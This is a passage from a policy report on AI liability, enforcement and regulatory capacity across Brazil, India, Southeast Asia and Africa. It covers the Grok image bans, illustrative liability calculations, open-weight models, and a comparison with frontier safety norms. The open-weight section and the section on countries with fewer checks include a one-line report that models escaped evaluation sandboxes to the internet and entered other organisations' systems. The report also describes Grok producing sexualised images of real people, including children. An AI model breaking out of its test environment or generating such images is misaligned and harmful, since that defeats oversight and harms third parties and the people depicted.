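Feitoza and Lins (2026), in *Grok, sexualização e nudez infantil*, attribute the worldwide block in mid-January to international pressure, including the bans in Indonesia and Malaysia. The timing is consistent with this, though Ofcom had also opened its investigation that week. Brazil's recommendation probably did not cause the block, since X says the block began on the day the recommendation was issued. The Asian bans are a more likely cause, because X was then preparing to meet Malaysian officials and xAI was negotiating with the Philippines.

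It is harder to say what xAI changed only for the Philippines. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) describes a modification for the local market, but if X had really introduced a worldwide block the day before, the Philippine promise may have added little. If the worldwide block was incomplete, a stricter Philippine version would have mattered only to Filipinos, and a photograph of a woman in Manila would still have been at risk from users in other countries.

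Neither kind of change fully worked. In mid-January, and again on 27 and 28 January, six Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves. Dias reports that it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, and the later round took place a week after X's worldwide block. Salvatico (2026) reports in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* that in June Grok was still making and hosting sexual deepfakes of celebrities and politicians.

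Blocking Grok seems to have been the quickest way to get commitments from xAI, but Brazil's orders were the better way to find out whether xAI was keeping them. The Southeast Asian governments gave up their main source of pressure when they restored access within weeks. They might have obtained a lasting fix if they had first demanded the kind of evidence Brazil did. Brazil, however, left Grok running while it waited for that evidence. India's threat to remove safe harbour came fastest and affected the posts, but it gave the ministry no way to check the model.

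Officials could test for this harm with a free account and a photograph. The Grok orders, like the WhatsApp case, therefore do not prove that a regulator could check a model for more technical dangers.

### Objections to blocking

Blocking Grok is crude because it also stops people from using it to translate a letter or write code. The regulators said that the restrictions were temporary and that the company could end them by installing safeguards. The bans in Malaysia and the Philippines were short, which supports this account. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes all three bans as "conditional and corrective". The governments also limited the bans to Grok and left the rest of X online, even though many of the images were spreading there.

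People can also evade a block. In January users in Indonesia and Malaysia could still reach Grok through X or with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. The regulators did not claim that their blocks would stop everyone. An incomplete block can still put pressure on the company, because most users will not bother to get around it. But it does little to stop people determined to make abusive images, who are the most likely to use a VPN.

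The most serious objection to these orders is the risk of political abuse. In 2022, Indonesia used the same 2020 regulation to block PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam because they had not registered with the government. Malaysian authorities have used section 233 against critics such as the artist Fahmi Reza, who drew a prime minister as a clown. In India, X lost a court case in September 2025 in which it argued that the government was using section 79 to censor the internet.

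The regulators answered that their laws already banned the images and that the harm was urgent. Henry Aguda, the Philippine technology secretary, said the government could not wait because people were using the tool to make child sexual abuse material (FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*). His argument justifies a fast block in this case. But the same officials decide what is unlawful and when the company has done enough, so they could also block a chatbot for offending a minister. Allowing only a court to extend the block past a short time limit would have reduced that danger without slowing the response.

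Idec made the opposite complaint in Brazil, where it had wanted a suspension. It compared the January recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". That criticism was fair at the time, but less so after the binding orders three weeks later.

### Fines, lawsuits and new rules

By early December 2026, none of the five governments appeared to have fined X or xAI over the images, although Brazil's authorities could have. In August, ANPD (2026) fined TikTok 153.7 million reais for failures in protecting children's data. It also suspended live streams on Discord, a chat platform, that month before turning its attention to AI tools such as ChatGPT (Panho (2026), in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*).

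Brazil also issued Decree 12.976 of 20 May 2026, which prohibits using AI to generate or alter intimate images of other people. In its monitoring plan for the decree, ANPD (2026) asks Google's and Apple's app stores to identify the most downloaded apps that can make such images and to provide their developers' contact details. It hopes to cover at least 95 per cent of relevant downloads, and will publish a notice if it cannot reach a developer by post or email. Including the stores is clever, because an anonymous developer abroad can ignore the agency's letters but still needs a store to distribute its app. The questionnaire is weaker, since the agency prefers "yes" or "no" answers with a short explanation. In late November the ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking AI platforms' safeguards as reports of child sexual exploitation rose (Jornal de Brasília, *Brasil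 cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil*, 2026).

In February, India's amendment on synthetic media shortened the deadlines for removing such images. The Grok notice may have encouraged the ministry, but the ministry had published the first draft in October 2025, before the incident.

The most prominent lawsuits are in the United States. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under their consumer protection laws and asked for compensation, C-Level Folha reports. The company blamed users for breaking its terms of service. It had taken the same position in July, when xAI sued a man in Texas it accused of using Grok to make sexual images of minors (Gonçalves, 2026, *xAI processa acusado de usar Grok para gerar imagens sexualizadas de menores*). Two weeks later, xAI sued Minnesota over a state law against AI-generated nudes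 (Magalhães, 2026, *IA de Elon Musk processa estado dos EUA para continuar gerando nudes*).

X has meanwhile found it harder to separate itself from Grok in Brazil. In August it had to give the electoral court a plan for protecting the October elections. The plan (X, 2026) describes Grok's developer as a separate company but covers both the social network and the chatbot.

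## How liability and enforcement affect frontier developers

None of the governments that acted against Grok in January 2026 appears to have fined its developer, xAI, yet the company changed the chatbot within weeks. Developers respond to the business they could lose as well as to the damages and fines they expect to pay. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Kenya, the expected payments are usually small because few victims sue, cases take years and collecting money from a foreign company is hard.

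### The economic case for strict liability

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses taxis as an example. Under a fault rule, a taxi firm whose drivers take reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Its fares leave out the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident, raises its fares and carries fewer passengers.

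Gabriel Weil applies the same reasoning to model releases in his case for strict liability on advanced AI. A developer that had to pay for the errors its tests missed might run another round of tests, or offer an agent to fewer customers at first.

Shavell finds that a fault rule works just as well if the victims are customers who know the risk. A diner who knows how often restaurants cause food poisoning takes that risk into account when deciding whether to eat out. But the arthritis patient cannot know how often a chatbot gets doses wrong, and the distribution company in Curitiba never chose to deal with the developer whose agent broke into its server.

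Strict liability also gives people who expect full compensation less reason to avoid the risk themselves. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides exactly the right incentives. This matters less for a wrong medicine dose, since few people would risk poisoning for a payment, than for a shop that lets an agent spend its money unsupervised because someone else will cover the mistakes.

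### An illustrative calculation

These arguments assume that the developer pays for the harm it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model causes 10 million dollars of harm a year in one country. Victims claim for 10 per cent of their losses, half of those claims succeed, and the winners collect 80 per cent of what the courts award. The developer would expect to pay 0.4 million dollars a year (10 million × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8).

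Suppose a safeguard costs 1 million dollars a year and halves the harm. It saves society 5 million but the developer only 0.2 million, so a developer that looked only at its legal costs would not buy it. If collective actions raised the share of losses claimed to 80 per cent, and a reversed burden of proof raised the success rate to 90 per cent, the developer would expect to pay 5.76 million without the safeguard. The safeguard would then save the developer 2.88 million, which is more than it costs, so the developer would buy it.

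| Situation | Losses claimed | Claims that succeed | Awards collected | Developer pays (million dollars) | Safeguard saves developer (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reversed burden of proof only | 10% | 90% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Collective actions only | 80% | 50% | 80% | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| Both | 80% | 90% | 80% | 5.76 | 2.88 |
| Both, but the developer has few assets within reach | 80% | 90% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.36 |

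The safeguard is worth buying only if the developer pays for at least a fifth of the harm. In this example, collective actions alone are enough to reach that share. Reversing the burden of proof is not, because helping claimants win does little when nine-tenths of the losses never reach a court. Brazil's consumer code has included both tools for decades, but they would have little effect on a developer whose assets Brazilian courts cannot reach.

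Courts could make up for missing claims by awarding claimants more than they lost. In the baseline case the developer pays for 4 per cent of the harm, so awards would have to be 25 times claimants' losses to cover all of it. Even Thailand's punitive damages are far below that.

The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity, lost customers and liability in other countries. If the risk of lawsuits in the United States already justifies a safeguard, Brazilians get its protection whatever their own law requires. Local liability matters most for safeguards that only local people need, such as testing a chatbot on the brand names of Brazilian medicines.

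Some harm never leads to a claim because nobody can trace it to its source. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages to bank customers in Lagos, the victims will not know which model wrote them, or whether one did. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the disappearing defendant problem. A collective action does not help, because the group has nobody to sue.

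### Damage beyond the developer's means

A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and may spend too little on its safety.

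Suppose a developer has assets of 100 billion dollars and runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars a year, but the developer expects to pay only 100 million, because it can't pay more than its assets. A safeguard that halves the risk would save society 500 million a year but would save the developer only 50 million. If the safeguard costs 80 million a year, a strictly liable developer won't buy it.

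Under a fault rule the same developer would buy the safeguard, because a careful company owes nothing and would save the whole 100 million. More generally, in Shavell's model, a fault rule can produce more care than strict liability when defendants can't pay in full. This is a serious point against relying on strict liability for the worst accidents, but it depends on the court knowing which safeguards a careful developer would have used. A judge in Chennai will often not know this about an AI model in California, and may accept whatever the rest of the industry was doing.

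Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, and Shavell (2005) compares it with requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Regulation by insurance* is the idea that insurers will do part of a regulator's job by charging risky customers more. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this requires a legal mandate here, because a company has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay. Once a company must buy cover, its premiums spread the expected cost of a disaster over the years before one happens.

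Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but Shavell notes that it may find it hard to judge how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. If it can't, cover may even make the customer less careful. The safety of frontier models seems similarly hard to judge. An insurer can confirm that a developer tested for dangerous behaviour, but can't easily tell whether the test would have detected it. Insurers also have few past disasters from which to calculate premiums.

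*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that liability is useful where people deploy AI, but considers it ill-suited to frontier development, partly because judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards. Brazil and India don't use juries in civil cases, and their judges can appoint experts, but the lack of expertise is still a problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) would keep liability but add regulation, because courts act only after the harm. It also wants developers to document their safety work thoroughly, which would lower the liability of responsible companies. This approach is more convincing, provided that the country has a regulator able to understand the documents.

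### The capacity of regulators and courts

The ANPD, the likely supervisor of frontier developers under Brazil's AI bill, grew from 50 staff in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026). But 188 are on loan from other public bodies and 171 are on temporary contracts. A law of February 2026 confirmed the ANPD's new status as a full regulatory agency, and the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) describes 200 new permanent posts for specialists, which were still unfilled.

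Funding for Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, has not kept up with its duties. *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho, 2025), a presentation to Congress, puts the agency's discretionary budget, which excludes most salaries, at 38.1 million reais in 2022 and 14.0 million in 2025. The plan for 2026 was about 15.6 million (roughly 2.8 million dollars), the smallest among twelve federal regulators. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, was due to receive 205 million. The ANPD estimated that it needed about 39 million in 2026 to take on its new duties.

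By October 2026, the ANPD had finished eight of the 36 penalty cases it had opened since 2020. Most of the 36 concern simple matters. The agency had asked 56 organisations to name a data protection officer and give the public a way to make contact, and it opened cases against 21 that did not answer. TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026) names Google among the organisations with matters outstanding. The ANPD will find it harder to get test results from developers than to get these contact details.

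Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, imposed only one fine in its first two years of enforcement, of 14,400 reais, according to the law firm TozziniFreire. Its August 2026 fine on TikTok's owner was more than 10,000 times larger, but the company could appeal, and Queiroz found no confirmation in the agency's accounts that it had paid.

Technical expertise is scarcer still. The agency is building an AI centre so that its own staff can analyse models (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). In December it opened the job of running its security incident team to outsiders, at about half of what a private company would pay (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*). Frontier developers pay far more than ordinary private companies, so the agency is unlikely to hire many people who have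 tested a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests such models, has had a budget of about 66 million pounds a year.

Comparable figures for the other countries are harder to find, but the available ones suggest different weaknesses:

| Country | Staff, money or powers | Notable penalty on a foreign technology company | Speed | Government testing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
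| Brazil | ANPD: 412 people; 15.6 million reais planned for 2026 | TikTok, 153.7 million reais; payment unconfirmed | 28 of the ANPD's 36 penalty cases unfinished | ANPD is setting up an AI centre |
| India | No AI regulator; 204.6 million rupees (about 2.4 million dollars) for the safety part of the five-year IndiaAI Mission | Google, 13.4 billion rupees (about 160 million dollars) in 2022, from the competition regulator; reportedly paid | 20 months to a provisional ruling in *ANI v. OpenAI* | Safety Institute, mainly through outside research projects |
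| Nigeria | FCCPC reportedly earned 56 billion naira in 2023, mostly from penalties | Meta, 220 million dollars; apparently paid | 38 months to investigate, nine for the appeal | No known team |
| Kenya | Data protection fines capped at 5 million shillings (about 39,000 dollars) or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower | None comparable | More than four years in the Meta cases without a trial | No known team |

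India spends about 0.2 per cent of its AI mission's budget on safety. Nigeria has shown that it can collect large fines, and an agency funded partly by penalties has a strong incentive to pursue rich companies, though those companies may then question its impartiality. Kenya's courts are open to bold claims, but the fines its data regulator can impose are too small to matter to a frontier developer.

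Courts are slow almost everywhere in this group. Brazilian courts closed a record 44.8 million cases in 2024 (CNJ, *Justiça em Números 2025*, 2025) and decided more cases than they received in 2025 (Nogueira, *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025*, 2026), but they still have tens of millions pending. Indian law requires consumer commissions to try to decide ordinary complaints within three months, but they have a backlog of more than half a million cases. Delay favours developers because they keep their money for longer, and because an injured person who needs to pay a hospital may accept a low settlement.

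### Local representatives, frozen accounts and blocking

The simplest way to reach a foreign company is to require it to keep a local representative who can receive court papers and answer for it. Brazil has gone furthest in enforcing this requirement. In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered X to block accounts he was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and in August closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative.

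On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint another representative. When it did not, he suspended X throughout Brazil, and anyone who used a VPN to reach it risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day. A panel of the court unanimously upheld the suspension. X lost access to more than 20 million users, many of whom moved to its competitors.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, reasoning that Starlink and X were part of the same economic group because Elon Musk controlled both. In September the court took about 18 million reais from the two companies' accounts to pay X's fines. X then appointed a representative, complied with the court's orders to block user accounts and paid the rest of the fines, bringing the total to 28.6 million reais (about 5 million dollars). Moraes lifted X's suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

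The fines were trivial for a man as rich as Musk. X gave way because it was losing a large market, and perhaps because Starlink was at risk. The method also put the money of SpaceX's other shareholders at risk, though they had done nothing wrong, and it let a single judge cut off a forum that millions of people used for political speech. A court should need a stronger reason than a shared owner to seize an affiliate's money.

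A developer that sells only AI would be less exposed to seizures than X was. Google, Microsoft and Meta have offices, customers and bank accounts in Brazil and India. OpenAI announced offices in São Paulo and New Delhi in 2025, but a local subsidiary may have few assets to seize. The developer's income is a better target, because a court can order local customers to pay the court what they owe the developer. This works best when the developer has a few large customers, such as banks, and poorly when it has many small subscribers who pay by credit card.

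A country can block a developer's servers, but doing so also hurts the country itself. When Indonesia blocked Grok, its people could switch to another chatbot. If Brazil blocked the servers through which hospitals and banks use a model, the software that relies on it would stop working, and the government would have to weigh that against the danger it was trying to stop. The threat of blocking is therefore most credible against a product that local businesses can easily replace.

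### Collecting a judgment in the United States

A victim who wins a judgment but can't find the developer's assets at home can ask an American court to enforce it. The United States has no general treaty on enforcing judgments with Brazil, India, Nigeria or Kenya, so state law applies. Most states, including California, have adopted a version of the same uniform statute, which generally favours recognition. The American court does not retry the case, but it must refuse if the foreign court system as a whole is not impartial or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. It may also refuse for other reasons, such as fraud or a contract clause that required the dispute to be resolved elsewhere.

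The statute does not cover fines and penalties, so Nigeria could not have used it to collect from Meta. Under the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal law, American courts also may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the claimant would have won under American law. A Brazilian who won damages because a chatbot invented a criminal record for him might therefore collect nothing in California.

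The warning case concerns oil pollution in Ecuador. Texaco worked in the Ecuadorian Amazon until the early 1990s, and residents sued it in New York in 1993. Like Union Carbide after Bhopal, Texaco successfully argued that the case belonged in the victims' own country. Residents then sued Chevron, which had bought Texaco, in Ecuador. In 2011 a court there awarded them about $18 billion, which the country's highest court later cut to $9.5 billion. Chevron had no significant assets left in Ecuador.

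In 2014 a federal judge in New York, Lewis Kaplan, found that the residents' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, and his team had obtained the judgment by fraud, including by promising a bribe to the judge who issued it. Kaplan barred them from enforcing it in the United States, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. The residents also tried to enforce it in Canada, Argentina and Brazil, where the Superior Court of Justice refused to recognize it in 2017. More than 30 years after the first lawsuit, they had collected none of the award.

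Chevron's victory rested on findings of fraud, so it does not show that American courts reject foreign judgments in general. In a less famous case that is more relevant to AI liability, a federal court in Florida refused in 2009 to enforce a Nicaraguan judgment of $97 million against Dole and Dow in favor of workers exposed to a pesticide. A special Nicaraguan law presumed that the pesticide had made the workers sterile and did not let the companies rebut this. The judge found the presumption incompatible with due process, and an appeals court upheld the refusal.

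Countries that make AI claims easier to prove should still let the defendant rebut them with evidence. Brazil's consumer code and the burden-shifting rule in its AI bill both allow this. A law that conclusively blamed the developer would help claimants in the local court but could leave them with a judgment they couldn't collect.

### Withheld features and local versions

Developers sometimes respond to an order by withdrawing a product. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered it to stop, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of disobedience. Meta complied, and two weeks later, without being asked to by the agency, it also suspended generative AI features in Brazil, such as a tool that made stickers from typed requests.

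The ANPD lifted its order on 30 August and let Meta train on most of the data. In return, Meta agreed to notify users, to make it easier for them and for people without accounts to object, and not to train on the data of under-18s for the time being. A full year of daily fines would have cost Meta only about 18 million reais, so the fine can't explain why it complied. Meta needed to settle the dispute because it wanted to launch its AI assistant in a large market. The assistant reached Brazil in October.

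OpenAI had behaved similarly in Italy in 2023. When the data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT used personal data, the company cut off Italian users for about four weeks, then restored access with age checks and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Shortly before restoring access, it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training. It may have planned that setting anyway, but the timing suggests that one medium-sized country can speed up a change for users worldwide.

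Whether a company makes a fix in one country or worldwide depends largely on what it has to change. Switching off a feature in one country is easy. According to the ANPD, for example, TikTok's compliance plan means that people in Brazil who watch without an account will see no advertisements and can't watch live streams. Training and maintaining a separate model for each country is much more expensive. A company ordered to make its model less likely to give dangerous medical advice would therefore probably either add a filter for that market or improve the model for all markets. The filter is cheaper, so a regulator with little technical skill should expect the company to choose it.

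A withheld product is sometimes a good result. If a developer delays a medical chatbot because it cannot show that the doses the chatbot gives are right, the law has worked. The harder case is when a developer avoids a small market because the rules are unclear, and people there lose a useful service with no gain in safety.

### Contracts and insurance exclusions

Developers can't use contracts to avoid liability to consumers in Brazil, but they can shift much of the cost to deployers. Standard terms for business customers usually cap the developer's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. They also restrict risky uses. OpenAI's policies, for instance, forbid tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved.

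Suppose the operator of the health app in Recife pays the arthritis patient 300,000 reais. Under Brazilian law, the operator can ask the developer to reimburse a share. If their contract caps recovery at the year's access fees, and those were 20,000 reais, the operator could recover at most 20,000. The developer might refuse to pay even that because the operator broke the rule on medical advice. The developer would then expect to pay close to nothing unless patients sue it directly, even though its model wrote the wrong answer.

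This arrangement has some merit, since the operator decides whether to use a general-purpose model for medicine and could have put a pharmacist in charge of the answers. But the operator can't retrain the model or see how the developer tested it. A rule that made liability caps ineffective for defects in the model would leave each company paying for harm caused by what it controls. Neither Brazil's AI bill nor Vietnam's law includes such a rule.

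Insurers are also withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. Similar exclusions could spread to other countries through reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. An app operator in Recife or Pune might then discover after an accident that it must pay from its own funds. If a small operator went bankrupt before paying the injured patient, the patient would have to pursue the developer instead.

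Developers have found insurance hard to get. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to 300 million dollars for AI risks, far less than the largest claims might cost. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. That money can probably cover ordinary claims. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. A disaster in a hospital network or power grid could cost many times more.

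### Open-weight models

Most of these pressures depend on the developer running the model itself. If a hospital in Fortaleza downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer provides no service that a regulator can block and receives no payments that a court can seize. The developer can't fix the hospital's copy and may not know it exists. The licence usually disclaims all liability. When South Korea's data regulator had the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend downloads of its app in February 2025, anyone could still download the model's weights.

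A patient injured by the hospital's system would in practice sue the hospital. In the illustrative calculation, the developer therefore expects to pay no damages, so the safeguard saves it no money, whatever the rules on claims and proof. The hospital pays all the damages and so has a strong incentive to be careful, but it can only choose another model, add filters or retrain its current one. Retraining may also make the hospital the legal developer of the changed system under Brazil's bill.

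A hospital that runs an open model itself has some advantages over a customer that rents access to a closed one. It can test the exact version it will use, keep every log, and be sure that nobody changes the model without its knowledge. A court could reasonably expect it to do these things. A small clinic that installs an open model to save money will rarely have the staff to do them, and its patients would be better protected if a health regulator tested the most popular open models once for everyone.

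Judgments are easier to enforce against some developers of open-weight models than others. Meta released its Llama models openly and earns large sums in Brazil, so a Brazilian court could make it pay. Developers without any local business are mostly Chinese. A Brazilian claimant could at least rely on a 2009 treaty in which Brazil and China agreed to assist each other in civil cases, including by recognising judgments. But the claimant would still have to persuade a Chinese court, and the Hangzhou ruling suggests that Chinese judges are wary of holding AI companies strictly liable.

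Products often combine open and closed models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that a Chinese start-up sold mainly to Westerners and built on models from both Alibaba, which publishes many of its models openly, and Anthropic, which does not. If such an agent emptied the bank account of a customer in Nairobi, the customer would first have to find out which model caused the error. Only the start-up would have the records, so if it had closed, the customer would have no one to ask.

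Open weights are most worrying when there is no deployer to sue either. A criminal who runs a model on a rented server to attack a bank in Lagos is unlikely to be found or to have money for damages, so the bank or its insurer will bear the loss. Only the developer, before publishing the weights, and the bank, by improving its defences, could have reduced the risk. Nigerian liability law can give the bank a reason to act, but it gives almost none to a developer that has no business there.

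## Whether these regimes strengthen or weaken global safety norms

Liability law in Brazil or Nigeria gives a frontier developer little reason to guard against the worst accidents. The rules written for those accidents come mostly from Europe and the United States and share four practices: published safety frameworks, tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports and outside audits. Brazil, India, Vietnam, ASEAN and the African Union have adopted few of these practices. Their laws mostly add what the global norms lack, such as compensation for victims, and there is little evidence so far that they weaken those norms.

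### The norms in late 2026

A *safety framework* sets out the severe risks an AI developer assesses, the results it would consider too dangerous and what it would do about them. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They also promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. None of the sixteen had its headquarters in Brazil, India, Southeast Asia or Africa.

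The EU and two American states have since turned much of this into law. The safety chapter of Europe's code of practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

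On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

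| Text | Safety framework | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Published | Internal and external | No specific duty | Outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| EU code (voluntary route to binding duties) | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where necessary | Before release | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | External evaluation; auditors where appropriate |
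| California SB 53 (law) | Published | Summary published with each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part |
| New York RAISE Act (law from 1 January 2027) | Published | Summary published with each new model | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not mentioned | Monitoring during training and use | Not mentioned | Each company hires an auditor |

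Outside audit is the weakest of the four. The final RAISE Act drops the third-party audit requirement that was in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The accord's signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. This objection has merit because an auditor can check only what its client lets it see.

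### How the regimes compare

In the table below, "present" means a binding rule in force. "Partial" covers voluntary advice, bills that have not become law, and duties that apply to some AI systems but not to the underlying model.

| Regime | Safety framework | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (bill) | Partial: documents mainly for regulators | Partial: systemic risk, with no specific dangers named | Partial: no deadline | Absent for general-purpose models |
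| India (voluntary guidelines) | Partial: suggests transparency reports | Partial: suggests regular testing | Partial: voluntary database | Partial: suggests audits |
| ASEAN (voluntary guides) | Absent | Partial: suggests regional tests | Partial: suggests a common approach | Partial: encourages third-party testing |
| Vietnam (law) | Absent | Absent | Present: first report within 72 hours in the gravest cases | Partial: certification of some high-risk systems |
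| African Union (strategy for member states) | Absent | Absent | Partial: suggests public registers | Partial: suggests review by an ethics board |

Vietnam's incident rule is the only entry marked "present" in the table, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to a developer that only sells access from abroad. Brazil would come closest to the norms if the Chamber of Deputies passed the country's AI bill.

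Peru is one of two other Latin American countries that have followed the same pattern. It passed a short law promoting AI in 2023, and its September 2025 regulation bans some uses and sets duties for high-risk ones. Those duties concern how people use AI, so they do not require a frontier developer to test for dangerous capabilities.

Chile's bill sorts AI uses into four risk levels, much like the EU AI Act. The Chamber of Deputies sent it to the Senate in October 2025, and it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

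### What other countries copy from Europe

Brazil's bill, Vietnam's law, Chile's bill and Kenya's stalled bill all borrow the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk. The European Commission proposed its risk levels in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models during later negotiations. Most countries have copied only the risk levels, but Brazil's bill also includes duties on general-purpose models. Vietnam's October 2025 draft did too, but the final law kept only the risk levels.

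These regimes have mostly copied the EU's risk tiers, which are the wrong part of its approach for frontier safety. Risk tiers work well for a tool that sorts job applications, because its danger depends on its use, but a model that can find flaws in a bank's network is dangerous whatever its stated purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's code of practice may indicate the norms that shape global expectations for frontier AI. So far the code has had little influence on these countries' laws.

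Copying the useful half need not be a heavy burden. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code has developers send the AI Office a report on each new model before release, covering its risks, the measures against them and external evaluations. Brazil or India could require the same report, with the same protection for trade secrets. California's law offers a precedent, since it lets a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard.

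### What these regimes add

None of the five texts provides compensation for victims. New York's act expressly gives injured people no right to sue under it. If the arthritis patient died after following the chatbot's advice, the developer would not have to report his death in California. The state's SB 53 covers deaths that follow a loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks, meaning risks that certain kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The European code sets a ten-day deadline for reporting a death. Brazil's consumer code, by contrast, would entitle the patient's family to compensation, and South Africa's might too.

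Compensation law can also help enforce the norms. If a developer promises in its published framework to isolate hacking tests and then runs one with an open internet connection, the hospital in Chennai could cite the framework as evidence of carelessness. Incident reports would be less useful to the hospital because California exempts them from its public records law.

The Grok episode is the best evidence that these governments act on harms that global safety norms don't cover. xAI was one of the sixteen companies that made safety commitments in Seoul, but those commitments concern severe risks from frontier models and did not require xAI to do anything about sexualised images of individual women and children. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot, and India and Brazil ordered X to act, though the results were imperfect.

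Disclosure is a further gap. Under the Seoul commitments, developers share the details they cannot publish with trusted actors, such as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. California law lets the state pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. Indonesia's government could therefore learn about a serious incident from the newspapers, even if tens of millions of Indonesians use the model. A country that wants these reports has to require them itself, as Vietnam does, or seek them through an international agreement.

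### Places with fewer checks

A developer might respond to strict rules at home by launching or testing risky models in countries with fewer checks. There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving a risky release to Brazil, India, Southeast Asia or Africa for this reason.

An American developer would gain little by launching a model abroad to avoid rules at home. California's law puts duties on the developer and defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, without limiting where that party is, so a launch confined to Kenya would still require a published report. A test run at home can also cause harm abroad. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems. Chinese developers have more room, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover services that a company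 offers only abroad.

The closest examples involve privacy. In May 2023 Google released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries, including India, but did not release it in the EU or Brazil until July. Ireland's data regulator had asked for more information before a European launch. Google was avoiding stricter markets rather than seeking out lax ones, but Indian users still received the product before European regulators had the information they wanted.

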